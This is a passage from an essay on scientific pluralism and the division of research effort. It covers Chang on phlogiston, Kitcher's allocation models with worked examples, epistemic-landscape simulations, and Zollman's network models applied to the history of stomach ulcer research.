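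Kusch's point does not settle this, because chemists could have been right to accept Lavoisier's theory and still have gained from a few colleagues working on phlogiston. Blumenthal and Ladyman's evidence is more damaging, because if phlogistonists had to keep inventing new versions of their theory to cope with each difficulty, there was little reason to believe it or to keep working on it.

Chang replies to arguments from a theory's record that once scientists have stopped trying to improve an old theory, the new one will solve more problems, so its later success does not prove that it was always the better choice. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to every abandoned theory. To show that phlogiston deserved more work, Chang would need to say what its supporters could have tried in 1800 that might have led them to the electron. Physicists discovered the electron in 1897 by studying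 electric currents in nearly empty glass tubes, work that owed little to the question of why metals are shiny.

Even the link between phlogiston and energy came from outside phlogiston research. In 1871 the chemist William Odling suggested that phlogiston had been an early name for what physicists now called potential energy. Physicists had by then worked out the idea of energy, so Odling needed only the old books on phlogiston to make the comparison.

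Chang's most promising example begins in 1800, when William Nicholson reported that an electric current turns water into hydrogen and oxygen. This seemed to prove Lavoisier right, but the two gases appear at separate wires, and it was hard to see how one molecule could break apart in two places at once. Johann Wilhelm Ritter proposed that water is an element after all, and that it makes hydrogen when combined with negative electricity and oxygen when combined with positive electricity. According to Chang, mainstream chemists excluded this theory without refuting it, and they had no convincing explanation of their own until Svante Arrhenius proposed in the 1880s that water contains ready-made charged particles.

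Ritter's theory had a definite problem to work on and experiments to do, so it may well have deserved more support than it got. But the question was not lost with him, because supporters of Lavoisier's chemistry worked on it throughout the century. One of them, Theodor Grotthuss, suggested that the molecules between the wires pass their atoms along a chain. Since a field can lose a theory without losing its questions, a funder who cares about questions should check whether the leading programme has kept them.

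### Which systems deserve support

Arrhenius nearly lost his theory. He described it to his professor, Per Cleve, who said it was very interesting and then said goodbye. Cleve later explained that people propose many theories and almost all soon disappear, so he had assumed this one would too.

He was probably right about most theories. No field can develop every theory, and Chang does not ask it to. In a passage that Gordin quotes, Chang changes Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" to "Many things go". He wants to support systems that put people in informative contact with reality, and admits that many of the theories that lost out deserve little attention. Gordin, who is sympathetic to much of the book, thinks Chang is surprisingly casual about how to rule out fringe theories.

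Anish Seal, who has reconstructed Chang's position, presses the same point. Chang relies on scientific values, such as predictive power and explanatory strength, to exclude practices like astrology. But an astrologer may have a different idea of what counts as a good explanation or a successful prediction. Seal argues that Chang assumes his own interpretation of these values without showing why the astrologer's is worse.

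That is a gap in the philosophy, but a funder may not have to close it. A funder has its own purposes and can ask for results that outsiders can check. Priestley could meet that demand, because anyone who heated a calx in hydrogen would see it turn into metal. De Luc could too, and outsiders could still check his results two centuries later. The requirement will exclude some programmes that are too young to have results, so the funder would have to make exceptions for small, early grants. Far more programmes would still qualify than anyone could fund, and Chang has no method for choosing among them.

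### Does pluralism become relativism?

Chang holds that a pluralist can support two contradictory systems without claiming that both are equally true. He describes relativism as idle permissiveness that gives up on judgement, whereas a pluralist judges which systems are worth developing and then develops them. He defines reality as whatever is not subject to our will. A chemist can choose what to call hydrogen but not whether it explodes, so every system can fail, even by its own standards.

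Chang later developed this into a theory of truth. In *Pragmatism, Perspectivism, and the Historicity of Science*, he treats science as a thoroughly human activity, even when it aims at abstract and objective knowledge. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), he holds that a statement is true to the extent that people can rely on it in activities that fit together and achieve their aims. "Water is H₂O" is true in this sense because chemists rely on it successfully in so much of their work. A statement from another system could also be true if people can rely on it in their own activities.

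Ross (2025), in *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, argues that Chang still doesn't escape relativism. Chang needs some standard from outside a system to judge whether the system as a whole is doing well, but every research community will interpret such a standard according to its own values. There is then no firm way to tell whether two systems merely differ, in which case both can stay, or conflict, in which case somebody has to decide which is right.

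Ross also thinks that pluralists misdescribe successful science. His example is the period from about 1920 to 1950, when biologists combined Darwin's theory of evolution with genetics. Ronald Fisher thought that natural selection acting on large populations drove most evolution, while Sewall Wright gave a larger role to chance in small, partly separate groups. They challenged each other's approaches for years, and Ross thinks this kind of friction makes scientists improve their theories.

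Ross's alternative is methodological monism, the view that scientists may work in many different ways but should treat their disagreements as disagreements about one truth. This need not mean funding fewer programmes, since a field seeking the truth would still have reason to support both Fisher's and Wright's. Ross also explicitly wants a view that encourages people to propose new hypotheses. But methodological monism does suggest that funders should be wary of supporting groups that never meet. Chang similarly ranks interactive pluralism above mere toleration, so he and Ross are closer on this practical question than their labels suggest.

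Ross and Chang's remaining disagreement matters most after one scientific system has won an argument against another. Ross sees this as a reason to stop treating the losing system as an equal. Chang would keep it as long as people could still learn from it. A funder can accept Ross's view of truth and still preserve some defeated programmes, because the funder might have misjudged which side won.

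### When dissent does harm

Chang's examples are mostly of people who sincerely wanted to understand water or heat, but some dissent has another purpose. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer, and fossil fuel interests have done the same with climate change.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue in "Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt" (2015) that such dissent can hold back knowledge as well as policy. Climate scientists have to spend time answering a stream of baseless objections, and some become afraid to work on certain topics or to state their conclusions as strongly as the evidence warrants.

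Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent is harmful if four conditions all hold. The first is that wrongly rejecting the accepted conclusion would have severe consequences for society. The second is that the dissenting research breaks established standards. The third is that it protects producers from risk by exposing the public to more of it, and the fourth is that the two risks fall largely on different people. If an oil company funded a study that denied global warming by choosing data to mislead, the study would meet all four.

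The condition about standards needs care because a field's leading group usually sets them. Polanyi's critics thought he had ignored the accepted physics of his day. But he had no industry behind him, and nobody would have come to serious harm if chemists had believed him, so the other conditions exclude cases like his. The definition is deliberately narrow and will miss some harmful dissent by sincere people.

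Chang's own principles offer a partial answer. He requires that no system suppress the others, so a campaign to frighten climate scientists out of their work breaks his rule, whatever theory its organisers claim to support. Funders can also refuse to pay for manufactured doubt and ask applicants who else is paying them.

Gordin raises a different kind of harm, which Chang does not discuss. Sometimes it may be good to lose knowledge. Sociologists have argued that much of the practical skill needed to build nuclear weapons would disappear if weapons designers stopped working. Anyone who wants to recover an abandoned programme should therefore ask what people might do with it.

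### Who does the work, and who pays

Complementary science avoids part of the funding problem because the people who do it already have other jobs. Chang is free to spend time on De Luc because his career does not depend on physicists' approval. His chemist colleagues lent him space, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave him a grant.

This arrangement suits experiments that one person can do on a bench with glassware and a thermometer, but it would not sustain a programme that needs a permanent team or a technique that takes years to learn. It may not even last, since Gordin wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, Chang was still the only person practising complementary science. Historians and philosophers have careers to consider, and few departments would promote them for doing experiments on boiling water.

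A larger active programme would need part of the field's budget, and Chang gives no rule for how much. A funder could agree with everything he says about water and give the neglected systems either half the budget or one per cent of it.

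## How many researchers should work on the less likely approach

Kuhn thought it absurd to calculate what share of a field should work on each theory, but the philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out how one might begin. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he asks how a community that wants an answer quickly should divide its researchers between two approaches when everyone agrees which is more likely to work.

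### Why sensible people may all choose the same approach

Kitcher starts by supposing that just before noon on 23 April 1787, during the chemical revolution, the evidence gave the phlogiston theory a 51 per cent chance of being true and Lavoisier's chemistry 49 per cent. At noon, in his story, Lavoisier did an experiment that reversed the figures. If every chemist backed the likelier theory, the whole profession would have worked on phlogiston that morning and on Lavoisier's theory soon afterwards. Each chemist would have behaved reasonably, but anyone in charge of the community would have wanted some people working on each theory.

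The distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it does not explain why anyone should work on the less likely one. Kitcher points out that someone who wants to reach the truth personally has as much reason to work on the likelier theory as to believe it. Working on the less likely theory makes sense only for someone who considers what everyone else is doing.

Kitcher then gives a simpler example, in which chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them. In Kitcher's story only model-building could have succeeded, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

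In his model, each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, up to a fixed limit. The best division of researchers gives the community the highest total chance of finding an answer.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. A field has 20 researchers and two approaches to the same question, A and B, of which only one can be right. A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and B has 30 per cent, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that neither is. If n people work on A, their chance of success is

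0.6(1 − e^(−0.1n)),

and n people on B have a chance of

0.3(1 − e^(−0.1n)).

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the n people finds the answer if their approach is right. It corresponds to each of them having about a 9.5 per cent chance, independently of the others.

Both approaches have diminishing returns, because the more people work on one, the more likely it is that a colleague would have found the answer anyway. The first person on A adds 5.7 percentage points to the chance of success, but the twentieth adds only 0.9. The first person on B would add 2.9 points. So if all 20 are on A, moving one of them to B raises the chance of success by 2 points.

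The field should keep moving people until one more person would add as much to A as to B. The rate at which each chance grows is its derivative, so the best n satisfies

0.06e^(−0.1n) = 0.03e^(−0.1(20 − n)).

Taking logarithms gives 0.2n − 2 = ln 2, so n is about 13.5. In whole numbers, putting 13 researchers on A and 7 on B is very slightly better than 14 and 6. The chance of an answer is then about 0.59, compared with about 0.52 if everyone works on A. About a third of the field should therefore work on an approach that everyone thinks is only half as likely to be right.

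Kitcher's general formula, slightly rearranged, is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k,

where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings for the better and the worse approach, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people (0.1 in the example). The second term does not depend on N, so the better approach should have about seven more people than the other however large the field is. The first seven researchers should all join A, and the eighth should start work on B. In a field of 100, the best division is nearly even, though by then both approaches are so close to their ceilings that the exact numbers hardly matter.

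### When everyone should join the better approach

The answer changes if an approach needs a minimum number of people. Suppose that neither A nor B has any chance with fewer than 15 researchers, perhaps because each needs a large instrument, and that the formulas still hold for 15 or more. Splitting the researchers 13 and 7 then gives no chance of success. With 15 on A the chance is 0.47, but the other five can achieve nothing on B, so all 20 should work on A, which raises the chance to 0.52.

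In this version, the best policy changes abruptly as the field grows. With 29 researchers, it is still best to put everyone on A, which gives a chance of 0.57. With 30, the field can staff both approaches, and putting 15 on each gives a chance of 0.70.

Kitcher's own version of a critical mass is gentler. Extra people help little at first, then a lot, then little again as the approach nears its ceiling. If x is the number of people on an approach, as a fraction of the number it needs to reach its ceiling p, its chance of success is

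p(3x² − 2x³).

If reaching the ceiling takes the whole field or more, everyone should join the better approach. But if it takes 15 people out of 20, and the ceilings are still 0.6 and 0.3, the best division is again 13 and 7. So a funder told that a programme needs 15 people should ask what 10 could achieve. On Kitcher's curve, 10 people would reach about three-quarters of the ceiling, but if 15 is a strict minimum, they would achieve nothing.

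Kitcher also returns to the choice between two theories, where the community wants to end up accepting the true one. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each is true, with q₁ a little larger and the two adding up to 1. If everyone works on the first theory, the field gains an amount u₁ if it is true and loses as much if it is false. If the field gives both theories enough people, it gains a smaller amount u₂ when one theory overcomes its difficulties and the other does not. Let p now be the chance that a true theory, given enough people, overcomes its difficulties. Dividing the field is better if

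pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

When the odds are 51 to 49, the right-hand side is only 2 per cent of u₁, so dividing the researchers is nearly always better. At 80 to 20, it is 60 per cent of u₁, and dividing them is better only if research is likely to settle the dispute and a late answer is worth almost as much as an early one. Kitcher had evenly matched theories in mind, and his argument is much weaker when one theory is far less likely than the other.

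### How a prize could divide the field

Most scientists choose their own approach, so Kitcher asks whether selfish motives could divide them among approaches the way a planner would. He imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

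With all 20 researchers on A, each has a 2.6 per cent chance of the prize. One researcher working alone on B would have a 2.9 per cent chance, so one switches. A second also does slightly better by switching, but a third would not. The field settles at 18 on A and 2 on B, with a total chance of success of about 56 per cent. Researchers acting only in their own interest therefore achieve about half of the possible improvement without a planner.

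The prize does not achieve the rest because a researcher who joins A takes part of their chance of winning from colleagues already there. If the field began with 13 researchers on A and 7 on B, someone who moved from B to A would have a 3.2 per cent chance of the prize but would add only 1.6 percentage points to A's chance of success. Researchers would keep moving to A until the field was back at 18 and 2. Kitcher shows that a prize works better when extra researchers quickly raise an approach's chance of success. Researchers then divide roughly in proportion to the two approaches' chances, which here would be two to one.

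The priority rule in science is something like this prize. It gives the first person to make a discovery nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Once chemists know the structure of a molecule, finding it again is worth little, though the rule may seem unfair to someone who comes second by a week. A researcher who gets almost no credit for coming second also has a reason to avoid a crowded race.

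A prize does not help when an approach needs many people to get started. In the 30-person field with a strict minimum of 15, nobody on A would gain by being the only one to leave. Kitcher suggests that heads of laboratories can solve this, because their students go with them when they change approach. A funder could do the same by paying for a whole group at once.

### When credit sends people the wrong way

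Kitcher assumes that researchers know the odds. Suppose instead that everyone in the example believes B has a 25 per cent chance of being right, when the true figure is 30. The first person to leave A would then expect a 2.4 per cent chance of the prize, less than the 2.6 per cent from staying. Nobody leaves, so a small shared mistake is enough to leave B with no researchers.

A planner can make a much bigger mistake at less cost. One who thought B's chance was only 15 per cent would still put three people on it, and the field's true chance would be about 0.57. This is a good argument for giving somebody the job of looking at the whole field, even if that person judges the odds no better than anyone else. (Researchers with independent opinions would not all make the same mistake, but communication between them can spread one, as the next section describes.)

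Credit can also favour approaches that produce results sooner. Many scientists lose sleep worrying that a rival will publish first, according to Arizona State University's *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021). A scientist with that worry, or with a three-year contract, has a reason to prefer a project that will finish soon over one more likely to succeed in the end. Kitcher's model excludes this possibility because he assumes that the ratio between the two methods' chances of success is the same over any period of time.

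He also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether other scientists can replicate a finding. The rule discourages them from trying, since the second person to obtain a result gets little credit. If a mistaken result from A gets the credit and nobody checks it, people may leave B when the field most needs them there.

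People can credit a discovery only if they hear about it. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that once we consider how such news spreads, the priority rule no longer looks like a fair reward for benefits to society. If researchers on a small programme are less well connected, they may expect less credit for the same discovery, which is another reason not to join the programme.

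Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, concludes that a good division of researchers depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. The example supports this conclusion, because even with perfect knowledge of the odds, competition for the prize left B with two people instead of seven, and a funder could pay for the other five.

### Followers and mavericks

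Real scientists usually know a good deal about their own part of a subject and much less about the rest, so they are not choosing between two approaches with known odds. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) tried to represent this with a computer simulation in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*.

Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, each standing for a slightly different way of studying one topic. Neighbouring squares might differ only in an instrument or a background assumption. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. Simulated scientists start on the flat ground and see only the squares next to them.

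Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving. "Controls" ignore everyone else and move uphill when they find a slope. "Followers" prefer squares that someone has already visited and found better than their own, while "mavericks" prefer unvisited ones.

After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited 17 per cent of the worthwhile squares, whereas 400 mavericks visited 90 per cent in 200 rounds. When Weisberg and Muldoon added 10 mavericks to 400 followers, the share visited by the whole group rose to 28 per cent. They thought this was more than 10 mavericks could have achieved alone, and concluded that the mavericks had helped stuck followers find better ground. Since mavericks probably cost more to support, they suggested that the ideal community has many followers and a few mavericks.

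### Errors in the simulation

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the program did not do what the article described. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the program also let them move to one that was equally good. So a follower on flat ground would step onto a new square and then step back, because the square it had just left was visited and equally good. Most followers spent the whole simulation going back and forth between two squares. A different fault made the controls stand still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground.

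The ranking changed once Alexander and colleagues had corrected the rules, though mavericks still did better than followers. In groups of 100, controls, who ignored all other scientists, visited about 74 per cent of the worthwhile squares within 500 rounds, compared with 37 per cent for mavericks and 23 per cent for followers.

When Alexander and colleagues mixed the two groups, they also counted each group's discoveries separately. Adding 50 mavericks to 100 followers did not help the followers, whose own share fell from 23 to 21 per cent. The mavericks contributed only their own discoveries. In the original program, mavericks had appeared to help followers get unstuck, but the followers were so prone to getting stuck only because of a programming error.

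Learning from others may also help only on some landscapes. Alexander and colleagues built more complicated landscapes, in which the value of each part of an approach depends on the other parts. Simulated scientists who copied one another's improvements made much faster progress when similar approaches had similar value. When value varied at random, copying made almost no difference and sometimes did harm, because a change that improved one scientist's approach could spoil another's. Nobody knows which kind of landscape a real field resembles.

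The corrections do not affect Kitcher's argument. He asks how many people should work on each approach, whereas the simulations test whether people should choose their approaches in different ways. A field could have a good division of labour even if everyone chose by the same rule. Alexander and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons for a mixture of temperaments, and claim only that Weisberg and Muldoon had not found such a reason.

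### Explorers and extractors

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, also pointed out that by Weisberg and Muldoon's own figures, a community of only mavericks did better than any mixture. Their simulation therefore never showed that a mixture was ideal. She thought the follower rule was unrealistic too, because followers repeat finished work for no benefit. Economists such as John Hicks, for example, built on John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* rather than repeating his work.

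In Thoma's simulation, no scientist tries to repeat another's work. "Extractors" look for an unvisited square as close as possible to the best discovery someone else has made, while "explorers" go as far as they can from what others have done. Thoma also varied how far scientists could see, which represents how much they know about other people's work, and how far they could move in one step, which represents how easily they can take up that work.

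When scientists could see and move only one square, mixing explorers and extractors had no real advantage. After 50 rounds, groups of explorers alone had found 15 per cent of the total value on the landscape, while evenly mixed groups had found only 8 per cent. Mixed groups did best once scientists could see and move three squares or more. At a range of 10 squares, they were also much more reliable than groups of extractors alone, whose results varied widely between runs. Thoma argues that this is because explorers can lead extractors to good ground only if the extractors can see where the explorers have gone and follow them.

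When everyone could see and reach the whole landscape, mixtures still did best, but progress was slower than at a range of 10. Thoma thinks progress slowed because extractors neglected the lower hill as soon as somebody found the higher one. This resembles Kitcher's original problem, in which everyone is drawn to the more promising approach.

So Weisberg and Muldoon's claim holds in a limited form. A mixed community can do better than a uniform one, but this depends on whether people can learn about unfamiliar work and take it up. Thoma's model is also highly simplified, with the same two hills, so it would be rash to use it to determine the right proportion of explorers.

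Thoma's most useful result for a funder may be that, in mixed groups at a range of 10, each extractor found more than four times as much value as each explorer, even though the group did better with explorers in it. A funder who judged applicants only by their own past discoveries would reject the explorers and make the community less productive. She suggests that explorers need some other reward, such as prestige or grants for novel work.

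### What the models leave out

The worked example probably exaggerates the benefit of dividing a field, because it assumes that only one approach can be right. Kitcher makes a similar assumption to simplify the algebra, and says that he would reach much the same conclusions without it. In this example, dividing the field is still better without the assumption, but the gain is much smaller. If A and B can each be right independently of the other, the best division is 16 researchers on A and 4 on B, which gives about a 0.53 chance of an answer, barely better than the 0.52 from putting everyone on A.

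The result is worse still if the approaches tend to fail together. Suppose B can be right only if A is right too, because both depend on the same doubtful assumption. Dividing the researchers 13 and 7 then gives a chance of success of about 0.48, so the field would do better with everyone on A. A funder who wants a second approach as insurance should check whether it depends on the same assumptions as the first.

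The formulas treat each person's chance of success on A as independent, but 20 people who trained in the same place and use the same data may all overlook the same thing. Later arrivals on A would then add even less than in the example, which is a reason to send more of them to B.

Neither Kitcher's model nor the simulations leave room for an approach that nobody has thought of. Kitcher starts with a list of methods, and on the landscapes every possible approach has a fixed place and value from the start. In the example there is a 10 per cent chance that neither A nor B is right, but the model has no way of assigning someone to look for C. It can't show whether that person would do more good than a fourteenth researcher on A. (It also ignores deadlines, which a later section considers.)

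The models measure success only by answers to a question that both approaches share. They leave out the value of keeping a different question open, as phlogiston chemistry might have done for the question of why metals are alike, and of preserving skills that would be hard to rebuild. A funder who cares about these things can still use Kitcher's model to estimate how much pursuing them would lower the field's chance of success. In the version where an approach needs at least 15 people, three researchers on B have no chance of finding the answer. Moving them from A to B to preserve B's skills and questions would lower the field's chance of success from 0.52 to 0.49, and the funder would have to judge whether that was worthwhile.

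## The stomach ulcer bacterium and the danger of agreeing too soon

Kitcher's model assumes that each approach's odds of success are known. In practice, researchers learn how promising an approach is by working on it or by reading the results of people who do. If everyone gives it up, no new results come in that could show they were wrong. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that a group of scientists can be more likely to wrongly abandon an approach when its members know more about one another's results. He later illustrated the problem with the history of stomach ulcers.

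### Palmer's biopsies

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the gut. By the late nineteenth century there were two explanations. One was that stomach acid eats into the lining. The other, which two researchers proposed in 1875, was that bacteria cause the damage. Over the next few decades several people reported seeing spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other animals. According to Zollman, scientists were still considering both explanations in the early 1950s.

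In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people, according to Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. About a fifth of the subjects were healthy, and the rest had stomach or gut complaints. Palmer examined stained samples of the stomach lining under a microscope and found no bacteria. He concluded that the bacteria earlier observers had seen were contamination.

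Palmer had used the wrong stain. Spiral bacteria show up clearly with a silver stain, but he used haematoxylin and eosin, which detects them poorly. (Zollman says it was the Gram stain, which has the same drawback.) The silver stain existed in the 1950s, but people used it mainly for nerve tissue, so it would have been an odd choice.

Interest in bacteria faded, and doctors had little reason to revive it because treating the acid seemed to work. By the early 1980s, according to the medical website Science-Based Medicine, drugs that neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. But the ulcers tended to come back when patients stopped taking the drugs. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities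 eventually fined him.

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren, using a silver stain, saw spiral bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall argued that the bacteria caused ulcers, but were met with disbelief. Marshall then drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Others repeated their work, and doctors now regard *Helicobacter pylori* as the major cause of peptic ulcers. Warren and Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

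Zollman thinks the delay happened because Palmer's study convinced so many people at once that hardly anyone was left to find the mistake. He does not blame anyone for this, because the study was large and careful, and each doctor who read it sensibly moved on to something else.

### Learning from one another's patients

Zollman adapted his model from one by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a group of doctors who have two drugs for the same disease. The doctors all know that the old drug cures half of all patients, but not how good the new one is.

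In each round, every doctor gives a fixed number of patients whichever drug they currently think is better. They then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. Doctors who use the old drug learn nothing from their own patients, because they already know its cure rate.

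In the 2007 version the new drug has only two possible cure rates, 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. After each round, a doctor multiplies the odds that the new drug is the better one by

((0.5 + d)/(0.5 − d))^(cures − failures).

Suppose d is 0.05 and a doctor who starts with even odds that the new drug is better sees four cures and six failures. This result multiplies the odds by (0.55/0.45)⁻², or about 0.67. The doctor's probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent, so the doctor goes back to the old drug.

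Zollman ended each run when everyone had returned to the old drug or everyone was almost certain the new one was better. He compared groups of three to ten people in which everybody heard from everybody else with groups arranged in a circle, where each person heard only from two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but more often on the worse drug. A third arrangement, a circle with an extra person in the middle connected to everyone, fell in between. When Zollman tried every possible network of six people, those with more connections again tended to be faster and less reliable.

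In 2010 he published a version in which the cure rate can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A doctor who starts out thinking every rate equally likely (a uniform prior) and then sees s cures in n patients will estimate the rate as

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Zollman ran this version for 10,000 rounds at a time and got the same ranking of networks.

### Five researchers and fifty patients

An example with invented numbers shows why sharing can do harm. The old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one really cures 55 per cent. A researcher with a uniform prior tries the new treatment on ten patients. If four are cured, the researcher estimates a cure rate of 5/12, or about 42 per cent, and drops the treatment. If five are cured, the estimate is exactly 50 per cent, and we assume the researcher carries on. The new treatment will cure four or fewer out of ten patients about 26 per cent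 of the time.

If five researchers do this without talking to one another, the chance that all of them drop the better treatment is 0.26 to the fifth power, or about 0.1 per cent. If they pool their 50 patients, they will all drop it when 24 or fewer are cured, which happens about 20 per cent of the time.

Pooling lowers each researcher's risk of being wrong after the first round from 26 to 20 per cent. Without pooling, the five researchers usually disagree, and on average one or two go back to the old treatment, but at least one nearly always keeps testing the new one. Researchers who pool all make the same choice, so if they go back to the old treatment, nobody is testing the new one and they never correct their mistake.

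The isolated researchers have to share their results eventually, or those who dropped the treatment will never find out that they were unlucky. But if they share them straight after the first round, they have the same 50 results as the pooled group and the same 20 per cent risk of dropping the better treatment. If those still using the treatment each try it on another 100 patients before everyone shares results, the risk falls to about 4 per cent.

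### Stubbornness

Disagreement can also last because people are hard to persuade. Suppose one member of the pooled group believes in the new treatment so strongly that she gives her hunch the same weight as 60 cures in 100 earlier cases. After the group's first 50 patients, she would give up only if fewer than 15 had been cured, which almost never happens. She will keep testing the treatment after her four colleagues abandon it, and they will see her results. This is much like Feyerabend's principle of tenacity. Zollman found that strong initial beliefs protected well-connected groups from settling on the worse option too early.

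Stubborn people can be wrong too. A colleague might be equally sure that the new treatment is poor, and give his hunch the same weight as having seen 40 cures in 100 cases. If the true cure rate is 55 per cent, he would need to see about 200 more results, on average, before trying it. That would take about five rounds if he hears from four people who each treat ten patients a round, and about twenty if he hears from only one of them.

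Limited communication and stubbornness can each help, but together they can prevent a group from ever agreeing. When Zollman tried initial beliefs that could carry as much weight as thousands of earlier cases, many of the poorly connected groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, and the fully connected groups became the most reliable. He concluded that a field benefits from what he called transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options properly and then ends.

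Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise argue, in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, that whatever keeps scientists working on different things can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. If ulcer specialists were still divided over *Helicobacter* today, many patients would be getting the wrong drugs.

### Only when the question is hard

Zollman's result depends heavily on the numbers he chose. In his simulations, the better option succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 per cent. A doctor who gives the better drug to 1,000 patients can expect 501 cures instead of 500. Chance typically moves that count by about 16 in either direction, so groups sometimes settle on the worse option.

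Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the circle's advantage over the fully connected group shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected groups found the better option 99.12 per cent of the time and the circles always found it. But the circles took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

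Zollman had written that the ranking of the networks stays the same whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but over much of the range of settings they could detect no difference between the networks. Sparse communication helped only when the two options were close, the group was small and each round brought in little data. In all other cases it only slowed people down.

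The five researchers above fit that description, with ten patients each and a difference of five percentage points. If the new treatment cured 70 per cent of patients, the pooled group would drop it only about once in a thousand times, so keeping the researchers apart would gain nothing.

Other models partly support this. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended Weisberg and Muldoon's landscapes and found that diversity helped only when the problem was hard enough. Rosenstock and colleagues also mention a 2008 experiment in which groups of volunteers searched for high-scoring areas and the less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. But well-connected groups do better when researchers sometimes try the less promising option of their own accord, or when some members are only trying to win the others over to their view, as the scientists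 paid by tobacco companies were. Zollman (2025) himself now describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex".

Even where the effect is real, asking scientists to share less is an odd remedy, since it applies exactly when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some people in a field keep investigating both options, or set a standard for how much evidence anyone needs before dropping one. In the example, the five researchers could share all their data but agree beforehand not to decide until each had treated 100 patients. They would then drop the better treatment only about 1 per cent of the time, less often than when they did not share data.

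A funder can keep a rival approach alive fairly easily by paying a group to work on it for a fixed period, whatever the early results. Researchers who would otherwise leave because of the evidence then have a reason to stay, and everyone else can read what they find. But the right length for that period depends on how noisy the results are, which people may not know at the start.

### What doctors were reading before Palmer

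The history of ulcer research may differ from Zollman's version. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer describe the usual account, in which researchers investigated acid and bacteria in parallel until Palmer's study appeared in 1954. Radomski and colleagues checked whether anyone had been investigating bacteria in the years just before Palmer's study.

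They searched PubMed, a large database of medical articles, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They could analyse 162 of the 184 papers they found. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them or summarised someone else's theory. The word "acid", or a word built on it, appeared in 145 of the papers. If these papers are representative, the field had already turned away from bacteria before Palmer, so he can't have been the cause.

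The idea that bacteria cause ulcers lost support for several reasons. Early in the twentieth century, Fenton Turck and Edward Rosenow had each blamed a different bacterium, both wrongly, and other researchers could not reproduce their findings. Rosenow thought that the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and wanted surgeons to remove the source. Critics pointed out that this surgery was dangerous and that people with such infections could be healthy. In 1943 the surgeon Lester Dragstedt introduced an operation that reduced stomach acid by cutting a nerve, and it worked well. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By about 1950 the usual view was that ulcers had several causes at once, so researchers were not simply choosing between two theories.

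Radomski and colleagues acknowledge that the search has limits. It covers one language and one database, and starts in 1943, so it doesn't show when interest in bacteria declined or how much there had been. They could not find reliable figures on how often other scientists cited Palmer. His study may still have discouraged people who would otherwise have gone back to the idea. But the evidence for his influence is weak, since it comes largely from later recollections, and anyone who wants to use the story as Zollman did now needs to provide better evidence.

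Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. In a suitable case, a field would have worked on the better theory and then dropped it, mainly because a misleading result had spread widely. Gregor Mendel's genetics and Alfred Wegener's continental drift were both neglected for a long time, but a widely shared mistake does not seem to have been the reason. More often, a disputed result starts a controversy, which keeps people working on both theories. A mistaken result that spreads more widely also reaches more people who might notice what is wrong with it.

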